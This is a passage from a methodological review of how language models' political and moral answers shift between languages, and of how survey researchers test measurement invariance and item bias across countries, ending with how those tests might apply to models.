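| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 | 4.78 | 5.63 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 | −0.94 | −1.92 | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 | 0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 | −1.31 | −1.75 | −1.53 |

Across both axes, 11 of the 13 robust shifts also remained after the rewording. But on the economic axis in Spanish, GPT-3.5's shift to the right disappeared, and four models had a robust shift to the left, up from one.

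Much of this change probably comes from shifts in the English answers. When the researchers replaced the official English text with the reworded one, four models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 units to the right on the economic axis. The average economic shift between English and Spanish with the official texts was 0.8, ignoring direction. Rewording the English thus moved most of the models further than switching to Spanish typically did. The comparison is imperfect because the team collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions and translating through German may have altered some meanings.

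Finally, Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the study with another online test, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. On its economic axis, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large scored further left in Spanish than in English, and GPT-3.5 no longer shifted right. Of these three leftward-shifting models, only Mistral Large had also shifted left on the official Political Compass. They conclude that scores in different languages are not comparable on either test, but that the direction of a model's shift often depends on the test.

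The IDRlabs results resemble those from the reworded Political Compass, though. Perhaps the official English wording was unusual, and these models answer economic questions slightly further to the left in Spanish. Five models and two tests are too few to settle this.

### Why other studies disagree about the size of the effect

In 2025, Helwe and colleagues gave the Political Compass to 15 models, varying both the language and the nationality they assigned to the model. Changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as widely as changing the nationality. This comparison exaggerates the effect of language, because changing the language also introduces translation errors, while changing the nationality leaves the statements as they were.

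Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) reduced that problem by using official translations in 14 languages. They tested seven open models, using eleven differently worded prompts around each statement. They still found significant differences between languages, and more language pairs differed in larger models. Larger models generally scored closer to the libertarian left, but this trend was absent or reversed in a few languages, including Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian.

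Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested models on 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties, in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian. Overall differences between the languages were negligible, although the models' answers supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When the researchers trained models on political preferences in English alone, the answers moved almost equally in all five languages. The models therefore do not seem to have a separate set of preferences for each language.

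The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement. Weeber and colleagues screened 15 models for robustness and kept six. A model that changes its answer when a question is slightly reworded will also tend to change it when the translation changes, so the screening probably removed the models most likely to show a language effect. The result may well hold for stable models, but researchers cannot assume it holds for a derivative that has not passed the same screening.

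Averaging could hide differences too. A model might be greener but tougher on immigration in German than in English, and get the same overall score in both. Random differences also cancel out more fully over 239 statements than over the 18 on the Political Compass's economic axis. If the differences were independent and equally large, the noise in the 239-statement average would be $\sqrt{18/239}$, or 27 per cent, of that in the 18-statement average.

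The content of the statements is another possible cause. Statements in voting advice applications are mostly about specific policies, while the Political Compass contains slogans whose tone is hard to translate. But Rettenberger and colleagues also used voting advice statements and found that smaller models stayed closer to neutral in English than in German. The choice of Western European languages can't be the full explanation either, since Levy Yeyati and colleagues found large shifts in French and Spanish.

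### Moral questions in many languages

If a model learned the morals of a language's speakers along with the language, its answers in Arabic should resemble those of people in Arab countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini. They used questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart on whether actions such as divorce and cheating on taxes are justifiable. They gave the model the questions in the languages and wording of each country's survey, adding a short instruction translated by ChatGPT. Since the model and the respondents answered the same questions, a poor translation is less likely to explain a gap between them. They asked each question ten times per language and, for multilingual countries, weighted the languages by how many respondents had used each one.

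The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but the variation did not match the differences between countries. Answers in languages from the same family did not clearly group together. The answers were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. Western and non-Western countries were closer to each other in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group mostly stayed the same or grew slightly.

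The pattern also depended on the topic. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost totally in every language, and more harshly than people do. On abortion, homosexuality, divorce and euthanasia, its answers varied less than public opinion and stayed near Western averages. On political violence, they varied more than public opinion. Vicario and colleagues write that the model was more restrictive than non-Western populations on abortion and related issues. This is hard to reconcile with answers near Western averages, because Western publics are generally more permissive on these issues. The sign of the reported gaps also seems to change meaning between topics, so it is uncertain whether the model was more or less restrictive than non-Western populations on these issues.

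The method itself shrinks some of the measured differences between countries. The model has one set of answers per language, so two countries surveyed only in Spanish get identical scores, even if their citizens' views differ widely.

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, four models answered the official translations of the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire in eight languages, 100 times in each. The study compares four languages it classes as Western (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with four others (Arabic, Persian, Chinese and Japanese). Scores were generally higher in the Western languages. MistralNeMo, for example, averaged 3.97 for care in the Western group and 3.13 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 5.

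MistralNeMo and Llama 3.1 scored higher in the Western languages on all six foundations. This could reflect a habit of giving higher ratings in those languages, since the questionnaire seems to lack reverse-keyed items, which would help offset such a habit. Centring the scores moves MistralNeMo's purity score from 0.24 points higher in the Western languages to 0.21 points lower. Its difference on care only shrinks from 0.84 to 0.39, so a general habit of giving high ratings cannot explain all of the variation.

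The study's significance tests also overstate the evidence. They treat 100 repetitions in each of four languages as 400 independent observations, so GPT-4o-mini's difference of 0.07 on loyalty has a p-value of 0.002. Repetition shows how consistent a model is within a language, but the comparison still has only four languages on each side.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 open models whether actions were morally permissible and compared the verdicts with people's judgements. In one data set, the judgements came from people answering in each of six languages, without translation. Agreement was still highest in English, with an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models may apply values that are foreign to Hindi speakers, but poorer comprehension of Hindi or more disagreement among the Hindi speakers could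 also lower the score.

The models' reasons differed less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used another model to classify the explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer. Those explanations appealed mainly to consequences in five of the six languages and mainly to duty in Hindi.

### Writing about politics in English and Chinese

Language also affects what models write when nobody asks for their opinion. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, drew 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and combined them with 100 writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the outline of a report. With three framings of each issue, in both English and Chinese, this made 36,000 prompts. They translated the issues and requests by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response by how favourable it was to the issue. Its labels matched human annotators'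 labels about equally well in English (F1 = 0.81) and Chinese (F1 = 0.80).

Subtracting the percentage of unfavourable responses from the percentage of favourable ones gives these balances:

| Model | China issues, English prompt | China issues, Chinese prompt | US issues, English prompt | US issues, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
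| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models wrote more favourably on Chinese issues when the prompt was in Chinese. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts also produce less favourable writing about the United States. The overall balances support this for the two Chinese models, but the two American models also wrote more favourably on US issues when prompted in Chinese. The US category is mixed and includes subjects such as the role of China's giant pandas in diplomacy.

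Lim and Röttger also measured how much the distribution of responses changed with the prompt's language and with the developer's country. Language made slightly more difference on average (0.066 versus 0.056, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions). It mattered most on Chinese issues, while the developer's country mattered more on most US issues.

Even careful manual translation does not solve the identification problem. "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" was among the five China issues with the largest language effect for at least three of the models. In English the phrase suggests covert propaganda, but the Chinese version, 中国的对外影响力运动, is less clearly negative. "Xi Jinping's approach to governance" also had a large effect, and its Chinese version uses 治国之道, a rather dignified phrase for the art of governing a country. Such wording may explain part of the difference but is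 unlikely to explain all of it, because the effect was also large for issues with more neutral names, such as China's push for technological self-reliance.

### A design that separates translation from language

To separate the effect of wording from the effect of language, researchers would need to vary the wording within each language, including English. Several teams could independently translate the questionnaire using TRAPD, while others wrote alternative English versions. Every model would then answer every version several times, with the answer scale presented in both directions. The differences between versions in the same language would indicate how much wording alone can shift the answers.

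Suppose scores from different versions in one language have a standard deviation of 1 unit on the Political Compass, which is plausible given how far rewording the English text moved most models' scores. With $k$ versions in each language, the standard error of the difference between two languages is $\sqrt{2/k}$, or 1.41 with one version each and 0.5 with eight. A study with one version per language could not reliably detect a shift of 0.8, and eight versions would still be borderline.

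More translations from English cannot remove a distortion that all of them share. For that, the researchers should write half of the items in English and translate them into Spanish, and write the other half in Spanish and translate them into English. If translation shifts scores by $\delta$ whichever way it goes, the average Spanish-minus-English difference is

$$D_{\text{English-origin}} = \lambda + \delta, \qquad D_{\text{Spanish-origin}} = \lambda - \delta$$

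The average of the two differences is $\lambda$, and half the gap between them is $\delta$. With differences of 1.8 and 0.6, for example, the model's behaviour accounts for a shift of 1.2 and translation for 0.6. This calculation assumes that the two sets of items cover similar topics and that translation distorts both equally. Farid and colleagues came close to this design by including data sets of English and Chinese origin, though these also differ in content and format. Agreement with the human labels was highest in English for the English data sets but in Russian for the Chinese one, so the language of origin cannot be the only influence.

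Researchers could also check the translation by randomly assigning bilingual people to the Spanish or English version. If the two groups answer alike, a large shift in a model's answers between languages probably isn't due to the translation. However, bilingual people are not typical of either country, and some may express different views depending on the language.

To test whether a derivative differs from its parent, researchers should give both models the same versions of the questionnaire in both languages. Suppose the parent scores 3.0 in English and 3.8 in Thai, and the derivative scores 3.1 and 4.4. The derivative is 0.1 points higher in English and 0.6 higher in Thai, so local fine-tuning has added 0.5 points in Thai beyond its effect in English. Any translation effect that is the same for both models cancels out. Before treating the extra 0.5 points as a change in values, researchers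 still need to test whether the individual items work the same way for both models.

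## Measurement invariance and item bias in human surveys

Survey researchers test whether an item works the same way in two groups by checking whether people who hold a value equally strongly answer it the same way in both. They can't directly observe how strongly someone holds a value, so they estimate it from the pattern of answers to several items.

### The factor model

Most of their methods build on an equation for one person's answer to one item:

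$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the answer and $\eta$ is the person's level on the construct, also called the factor. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the answer rises when $\eta$ rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer of someone whose $\eta$ is zero, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misreading or a passing mood. Because an unobserved quality has no natural unit, researchers usually set the average of $\eta$ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in one group, then place the other group on that scale.

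Suppose an item about obedience to parents has a loading of 0.8 in both English and Spanish, but an intercept of 2.0 in English and 2.6 in Spanish. If an English speaker and a Spanish speaker both have $\eta = 1$, their answers, leaving out $\varepsilon$, are 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 and 2.6 + 0.8 = 3.4. They hold the value equally strongly, and the 0.6 gap comes entirely from the intercepts. A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would place the Spanish speaker 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations higher on the construct. A milder translation or a habit of choosing high numbers could produce such a gap.

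An item is invariant if knowing a person's group $g$ adds nothing to a prediction of the answer once $\eta$ is known:

$$P(x \mid \eta, g) = P(x \mid \eta)$$

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, stress that invariance does not require equal scores. If two countries score very differently on an invariant questionnaire, they differ in the construct it measures.

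### What each level of invariance permits

Researchers distinguish levels of invariance, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | Nothing numerical |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Associations with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Associations and averages |
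| Strict | Also the variance of $\varepsilon$ | The same as at the scalar level |

Configural invariance fails if, for example, an item about obedience correlates with religious faith in one country and with respect for teachers in another. The two populations then seem to be answering questions about different things. Even when configural invariance holds, a one-unit difference in the construct may change the answers by different amounts in each country.

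Metric invariance, which means equal loadings across countries, lets researchers compare how strongly a construct is linked to a variable such as age. If $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to age, the covariance between an item and age is the loading $\lambda$ times the covariance between the construct and age. The intercept is a constant, so it doesn't affect the covariance. If the loading were 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, the link with age would look half as strong in the second country even if it were identical in both.

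To compare averages they need scalar invariance. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the two groups' averages on the construct and the loadings are equal, the difference between their average answers is

$$\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2 = \lambda(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\tau_1 - \tau_2)$$

and only equal intercepts remove the last term. Most researchers ignore strict invariance because it has no bearing on either kind of comparison.

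Steinmetz's *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* (2013) found that unequal intercepts distort averages more than unequal loadings do. This is because, in the equation, an intercept shift of 0.6 moves everyone's score by 0.6, while a loading of 0.6 instead of 0.8 moves a person's score by only 0.2 times their distance from zero on the construct, which is almost nothing for people near the average.

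Even scalar invariance does not make every comparison between individuals valid. Sočan shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that people from different groups with the same total score can have different expected levels of the construct, unless the groups have the same average and their scores are equally reliable. Suppose the reliability is 0.7 in both groups, the average scores are 2 and 4, and one person from each group scores 3. Part of each score is probably random error, so the best estimate for each person lies closer to their group's average, at 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.7 for one and 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 3.3 for the other.

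### The usual test and its cut-offs

The standard test of measurement invariance is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies which items belong to which construct, and a program searches for the loadings, intercepts and error variances that best reproduce each group's averages and the covariances between its items. The researcher fits the model three times. In the configural model every group has its own loadings and intercepts, in the metric model the groups share their loadings, and in the scalar model they share their intercepts too. Each step makes the model less flexible, so the fit normally gets worse, and the researcher rejects that level of invariance if it gets much worse.

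Researchers used to judge invariance with a chi-square test. The test statistic grows with sample size, so in a survey of 50,000 people the test will reject invariance over differences too small to matter. Researchers now rely mostly on two indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far a model improves on one in which the items are unrelated, and equals 1 for a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit relative to the model's flexibility, and equals 0 for a perfect fit. Under cut-offs that Chen proposed in 2007, a step passes if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. For example, if the CFI falls from 0.965 to 0.960 at the metric step and then to 0.920 at the scalar step, the data support metric invariance but not scalar invariance.

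These cut-offs are conventions, and for many purposes they are applied to the wrong quantity. A fall in the CFI summarises the misfit of the whole model, so one badly shifted item can go unnoticed among twenty good ones. A failed test also doesn't show whether two countries' averages are off by a tiny amount or by a full point. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) cites Oberski's argument that researchers should instead examine how much the unequal loadings and intercepts change their conclusions.

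A more basic difficulty with short scales is that a one-construct model of three items will generally fit perfectly whether or not the items belong together. The model has six parameters (three loadings and three error variances) to reproduce six observed values (three variances and three covariances). Bratt therefore had to analyse two three-item scales jointly to get a configural model that could fail.

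### Settling for less than full invariance

Full scalar invariance is rare in surveys of many countries, so methodologists have developed weaker standards.

Under partial invariance, two items per construct must have equal loadings and intercepts across groups, which puts the groups on a common scale, and the other items may differ. Simulation results differ on whether two equal items are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite two studies, one of them by Steinmetz, that found they were not, and a later, more detailed study by Pokropek and colleagues that found they were enough under various conditions. The researcher must also choose which items to let differ, usually by freeing the one that most improves the model's fit and repeating, so judgement and luck can affect the result.

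Approximate invariance lets every loading and intercept differ slightly between groups. In the Bayesian version, the researcher starts by assuming that these differences are scattered around zero with a small variance, such as 0.01. That is a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95 per cent of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero, and an intercept gap of 0.6 would be six standard deviations out. The method works well when many small differences cancel out. When a few differences are large, it pulls them towards the average and distorts the parameters that were equal across groups.

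The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, starts from the configural model. That model fits equally well whatever average and variance the researcher gives each group on the construct, because the loadings and intercepts can adjust. Alignment chooses the averages and variances that make as many loadings and intercepts as possible nearly equal across groups and concentrate the differences in a few. As a rule of thumb, Leitgöb and colleagues expect the method to work when fewer than 20 per cent of these parameters differ between groups, though it has worked in simulations where half of them differed.

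Alignment works only if the simplest explanation is the true one. Suppose five items each have a loading of 0.8, and two countries have the same average on the construct. If one Spanish intercept is 0.6 too high, alignment will correctly identify that item. If four are 0.6 too high, it will instead place the Spanish speakers 0.75 units higher on the construct and treat the one sound item as the exception. If all five are 0.6 too high, the results will show full invariance and a false difference in values, because no method that only compares items with each other can detect a shift they all share.

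### Testing one item at a time

Psychologists who build educational tests came to the same problem by looking for individual questions that were unfair to one group. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when two groups answer it differently despite having the same level of the construct. Researchers can estimate DIF by adding a term for group membership to the factor model, as $x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \beta G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is 0 for English and 1 for Spanish. In the obedience example, $\beta$ is 0.6. Poor translation can cause DIF, but so can laws, customs and differences in education.

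An older test, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, needs no factor model. The researcher sorts people into strata by total questionnaire score, so that those in a stratum have roughly the same level of the construct, and then compares the two groups' answers to one item within each stratum. For example, the researcher might find that in one stratum 40 of 50 English speakers agree with an item, compared with 25 of 50 Spanish speakers.

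| | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 10 |
| Spanish | 25 | 25 |

The odds of agreeing are 40/10 = 4 in English and 25/25 = 1 in Spanish, so the odds ratio is 4. Without DIF it would be close to 1. The samples are small, so the estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 9.7.

To pool the strata, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers who agree and disagree in the first group in stratum $k$, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers in the second group, and $N_k$ the total. The pooled odds ratio is

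$$\hat{\alpha}_{\text{MH}} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

A chi-square test then checks whether the odds ratio differs from 1. For the single stratum above, the statistic is 8.5, over the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Here too, large samples make trivial DIF significant, so testing organisations also look at the size of the DIF. The Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, multiplies the logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. It classes DIF as large if the absolute value of the result is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1. An odds ratio of about 1.9 gives an absolute value of 1.5, and a ratio of 4 gives 3.3.

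DIF is uniform if it favours the same group by the same amount at every level of the construct, which corresponds to unequal intercepts in the factor model. It is non-uniform if its size or direction depends on the level, which corresponds to unequal loadings. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure can miss non-uniform DIF completely. For example, in a second stratum, of people with higher total scores, 25 of 50 English speakers and 40 of 50 Spanish speakers might agree, giving an odds ratio of ¼. Pooling this with the first stratum, where the odds ratio is 4, gives (10 + 2.5)/(2.5 + 10) = 1, although the item works differently for the two groups in each stratum.

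Logistic regression can detect both kinds. If $P$ is the probability of agreeing, $S$ the total score and $G$ the group, the researcher fits

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (S \times G)$$

first with only the score, then with the group added, and then with the product of the two. If $\beta_3$ is zero, $\beta_2$ measures uniform DIF. It would be $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if every stratum had an odds ratio of 4. A $\beta_3$ other than zero means that the gap changes with the score. A version for ordered answers handles four- or six-point scales without reducing them to agree and disagree.

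### Finding a fixed point

Both tests match people on a total score, but that score includes the items being tested. If three of ten items favour one group, its members have inflated totals, and the seven sound items will seem to be biased against them. Researchers therefore try to match on anchor items, which they have reason to believe are free of DIF. They often find these by removing flagged items from the total and testing again until the set of flagged items stops changing. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, describe an iterative form of logistic regression for this purpose. Like alignment, the procedure assumes that most items are sound, and a questionnaire in which every item shifts by the same amount has no usable anchors.

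In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed a way to address this problem using information beyond the original survey questions. In their method, called anchoring vignettes, respondents rate themselves and then a few invented people on the same scale. For political influence, one vignette might describe somebody who lacks clean water and can do nothing about it, and another somebody whose neighbours have organised and got the government to act. Since everyone reads about the same invented people, differences in the ratings of those people show differences in how respondents use the scale.

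With two vignettes, a respondent's self-rating can fall below both, level with the lower one, between them, level with the higher one, or above both, and this position replaces the original rating. For example, suppose two respondents each rate themselves a 3. One who rates the invented people a 1 and a 4 is in the middle position, while one who rates them a 4 and a 5 is in the lowest. King and colleagues found that Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexico had competitive national elections and China did not. The order reversed once they compared each respondent's self-rating with the vignettes.

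The correction assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the invented people, and that the vignettes convey the same level of the construct in every country. The second assumption is harder to satisfy for values than for political influence or health. A vignette about a woman who attends a religious service every week may suggest deep personal faith in one country and mere social conformity in another. Schwartz's portraits look like vignettes but can't be used for this correction, because respondents rate only how much they resemble the person described and don't rate the person.

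### How the questionnaires fare with people

None of the instruments that researchers most often give to language models has a clean record of scalar invariance across many countries.

The World Values Survey, which supplies the questions for the cultural map, has done worst. According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods reported in 2016 that its value orientations lacked both configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Comparing two countries requires the questions to work the same way in both, so on this evidence the map's distance between Sweden and Finland has better support than its distance between Finland and Jordan. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls trying with Hermann Dülmer to test self-expression values, one of the map's two dimensions. The software never reached a solution, which Rudnev attributes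 to too much non-invariance.

Welzel later built a related index of emancipative values from the same survey, covering personal autonomy, gender equality, choice in matters such as abortion and divorce, and people's voice in public life. In 2018 Boris Sokolov found that the index mixes different value dimensions, and that this affects its apparent associations with political outcomes, including effective democracy. However, using a Bayesian test of approximate invariance, Sokolov concluded that researchers could validly measure and compare the part about choice across countries. A study that used only those questions would therefore allow more reliable comparisons than one that used the whole index, though it would cover far less.

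Schwartz's questionnaire does better. Wightman and colleagues cite two studies of the short version in the European Social Survey, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) and Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011), which found stronger cross-national validity and metric invariance. In the earlier study, which covered 20 countries, Davidov and colleagues had to merge some neighbouring values, leaving seven instead of ten, and did not find scalar invariance. Researchers can therefore compare how strongly security values predict attitudes to immigration in Poland and Portugal, but they cannot conclude from this study that Poles value security more.

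The short version also makes the usual remedy, partial invariance, hard to apply. Partial invariance requires two items that are equal across groups, and this version has only two portraits for each value except universalism, which has three. For the other nine values, partial invariance is therefore the same as full invariance. Merging values gives each scale more items but loses distinctions that Schwartz's theory makes.

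Studies disagree on whether the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has even the same basic structure everywhere. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) tested the short form in 30 societies and found five distinct foundations in both Western and non-Western groups, but with different loadings. This result supports configural invariance but counts against metric invariance, so neither average scores nor their relationships with other variables can be safely compared between the two groups. Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested the questionnaire in 27 countries and found less support for the five foundations themselves.

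Atari and colleagues drew on 25 populations when they developed the 2023 revision. Items written with several cultures in mind are less likely to suit only Americans, but their intercepts may still differ between populations. A researcher comparing average loyalty scores in Japan and France therefore has to test whether the loyalty items have equal intercepts in those two countries.

### The case against strict invariance

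Some prominent users of these surveys reject the standard that the surveys fail. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, argue that a measure should be judged mainly by how it relates to things outside the questionnaire. Their example is emancipative values, whose items can fail to correlate among individuals even when the country averages correlate strongly with other features of societies. Replying to Rudnev in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complains that scholars preoccupied with internal coherence discard constructs that are strongly linked to their expected correlates.

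Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, trace much of the non-invariance that these tests find to answer scales with fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to 10, a country with an average of $m$ can have a variance of at most $(m-1)(10-m)$. The maximum is 20.25 for an average of 5.5, but only 4.25 for an average of 1.5. If nearly everyone in a country rejects homosexuality, the answers hardly vary, so they cannot covary much with anything else, and the item's loading falls. The test then flags the item because the country's opinion is extreme, even if its citizens understand the question.

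This is a good reason not to treat every failed test as a sign of misunderstanding, but it does not make the averages accurate. If nearly everyone in two countries chooses 1, the countries will look alike even if disapproval is much more intense in one of them, because the scale stops at 1.

Welzel and colleagues also question the factor model, which assumes that an underlying attitude causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative model, the items instead make up the construct. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a survey can measure by adding up units of beer, wine and spirits even if people who drink more beer do not drink more wine. If emancipative values are a total of this kind, low correlations between the items are not a defect. Sokolov argues, partly from thought experiments, that the values are an underlying attitude instead. Even under a formative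 model, totals aren't comparable between countries if a "unit" is a larger glass in one of them.

Their last argument is that errors in individual answers largely cancel out over a thousand respondents, so country averages can be sound even when individual scores are not. This is true of random error, but an intercept shift moves every respondent's score in the same direction, so it stays in the average.

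Meuleman and colleagues defended invariance testing in 2023. By Bratt's account, they replied that a plain average of items already assumes a factor model, and an unrealistically strict one, in which items contain no error and every country has the same loadings and intercepts. They also used empirical examples to show that relying only on theory and correlations with outside variables can produce biased measures. Bratt observes that they did not address the distinction between individual scores and country averages. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues conceded that a narrow use of factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but held that a measure can have the expected correlations and still be biased. In their 2023 rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert offered a mathematical proof that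 non-invariance follows from differences between group averages on scales with fixed ends.

### The General System Justification Scale

In *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) reanalysed answers from 30 countries to the General System Justification Scale, which has eight items on whether people regard their society as fair, such as "Everyone has a fair shot at wealth and happiness". Vesper and colleagues had found no scalar invariance in the same data and concluded that researchers should not compare the countries' averages. Kusano and colleagues argue that strict invariance standards arose from a concern for fairness when schools and employers select individuals, and that researchers who study whole societies want to keep the cultural differences that a selection test should remove.

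Countries with very low averages, including Serbia, Lebanon and Greece, also had the least variation in their answers, as the argument about fixed ends predicts. When Kusano and colleagues grouped the countries by how much answers varied, only the group with the most variation, which included Britain, the United States and Russia, reached acceptable scalar invariance. Alignment flagged 52 per cent of the parameters as unequal. It also reduced the standard deviation across countries from 0.70 to 0.14, and the aligned scores correlated at only 0.44 with the original ones. Turkey, Serbia and Greece moved from far below India to slightly above it.

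They then compared both sets of scores with outside data. The original averages correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's quality-of-government indicators. Two of the three outside measures, quality of government and social mobility, were more strongly related to the original averages than to the aligned scores. The two reverse-keyed items, which Vesper and colleagues had dropped for their low loadings, were among the best at separating countries, and one of them correlated at 0.72 with quality of government. Standard practice had thus removed informative items that also protect against acquiescence.

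The poor performance of the aligned scores is weaker evidence about invariance than it seems. With 52 per cent of parameters unequal, the data were far outside the range in which Leitgöb and colleagues would confidently expect alignment to work. A correlation of 0.60 from 30 countries is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.79.

A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, attacks the use of outside correlations directly. If $z$ is the quality of government and the countries have equal loadings, the covariance between $z$ and the countries' average answers is

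$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{x}, z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha, z) + \mathrm{Cov}(\tau, z)$$

Suppose the first term is 0.3. If intercepts are higher in well-governed countries and the second term is also 0.3, the link doubles to 0.6. If people in badly governed countries praise the system out of caution, the second term might be −0.3, and the link would disappear. The commentary reports simulations, matched to the 30-country data, in which unequal intercepts inflated correlations, suppressed them or made them unstable. Adjusting for the age and sex of each sample, as Kusano and colleagues did, does not correct an intercept shift in a single item.

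Correlations with outside measures are also better evidence for a whole set of countries than for any two of them. A correlation of 0.60 leaves 64 per cent of the variation between countries unexplained, so a typical country's score lies about 0.56 points from the score predicted from its quality of government. Some of that distance may be real and some may be bias. India, for example, scores high on system justification and low on all three outside measures, and we cannot tell from the correlation whether this mismatch is real or due to bias. Kusano and colleagues accept that their approach needs many countries and would not work well for comparing only Japan and the United States.

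### When the choice of method matters

How much adjusting for non-invariance changes the results depends on the questionnaire. Bratt compared plain averages with aligned scores for trust in other people and trust in political institutions, using 546,954 respondents from 39 countries in eleven rounds of the European Social Survey. Scalar invariance failed by Chen's cut-offs, but the two kinds of country score still correlated at 0.98 or higher in every round, compared with 0.44 for system justification. Plain averages would have been good enough for ranking countries on trust, but their confidence intervals were narrower than those of the aligned scores, which made the results look more certain than they were. Plain averages also did worse for some changes over time within a country. For political trust in Belgium, the two kinds of score correlated at only 0.79 across rounds.

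Invariance testing should have caught a flawed comparison in the same data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned, but it did not fall in this way in countries that had kept their interviewers. People probably give more trusting answers face to face. Yet alignment found fewer unequal parameters in that round than in the rounds before and after it (for social trust, 6.9 per cent compared with 7.6 and 11.4 per cent). If the change of method lowered all the trust items together, it would have looked exactly like a real loss of trust. Leitgöb and colleagues had written that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". Bratt's result contradicts that, unless the pandemic reduced trust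 only in the nine countries that changed their method.

Some methodologists now treat a failed invariance test as information about a society. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* proposes that researchers draw up an explicit causal model of what makes an item behave differently and include those causes in the analysis. Researchers must also decide what the item should measure, as the World Values Survey question on homosexuality shows. An overwhelming majority of Libyans reject homosexuality, and the item fails both metric and scalar invariance. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to bias, because same-sex relationships are a crime in Libya and respondents may not want to tell an interviewer they approve of them. Welzel and colleagues regard the law as part of the repressive culture the item is meant to measure. A researcher interested in what Libyans privately think should adjust for the law,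 while one interested in what people in Libya can openly say should leave the answers unadjusted.

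## Applying invariance tests to language models

To compare a model's average score in Thai with its average in English, a researcher needs scalar invariance, meaning equal loadings and intercepts in the two languages. The usual tests estimate these from many people who hold the value to different degrees. An item's loading is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \eta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

where $x$ is the answer and $\eta$ the respondent's level on the construct. If everyone in the sample has the same $\eta$, the denominator is zero and the loading is undefined. A single model answering in a single language seems to be a sample of this kind. Its average answer to an item estimates the sum $\tau + \lambda\eta$, and asking again only makes the estimate of that sum more precise. With a loading of 0.8, an average of 3.6 fits an intercept of 2.0 and a level of 2, but it fits an intercept of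 2.8 and a level of 1 equally well.

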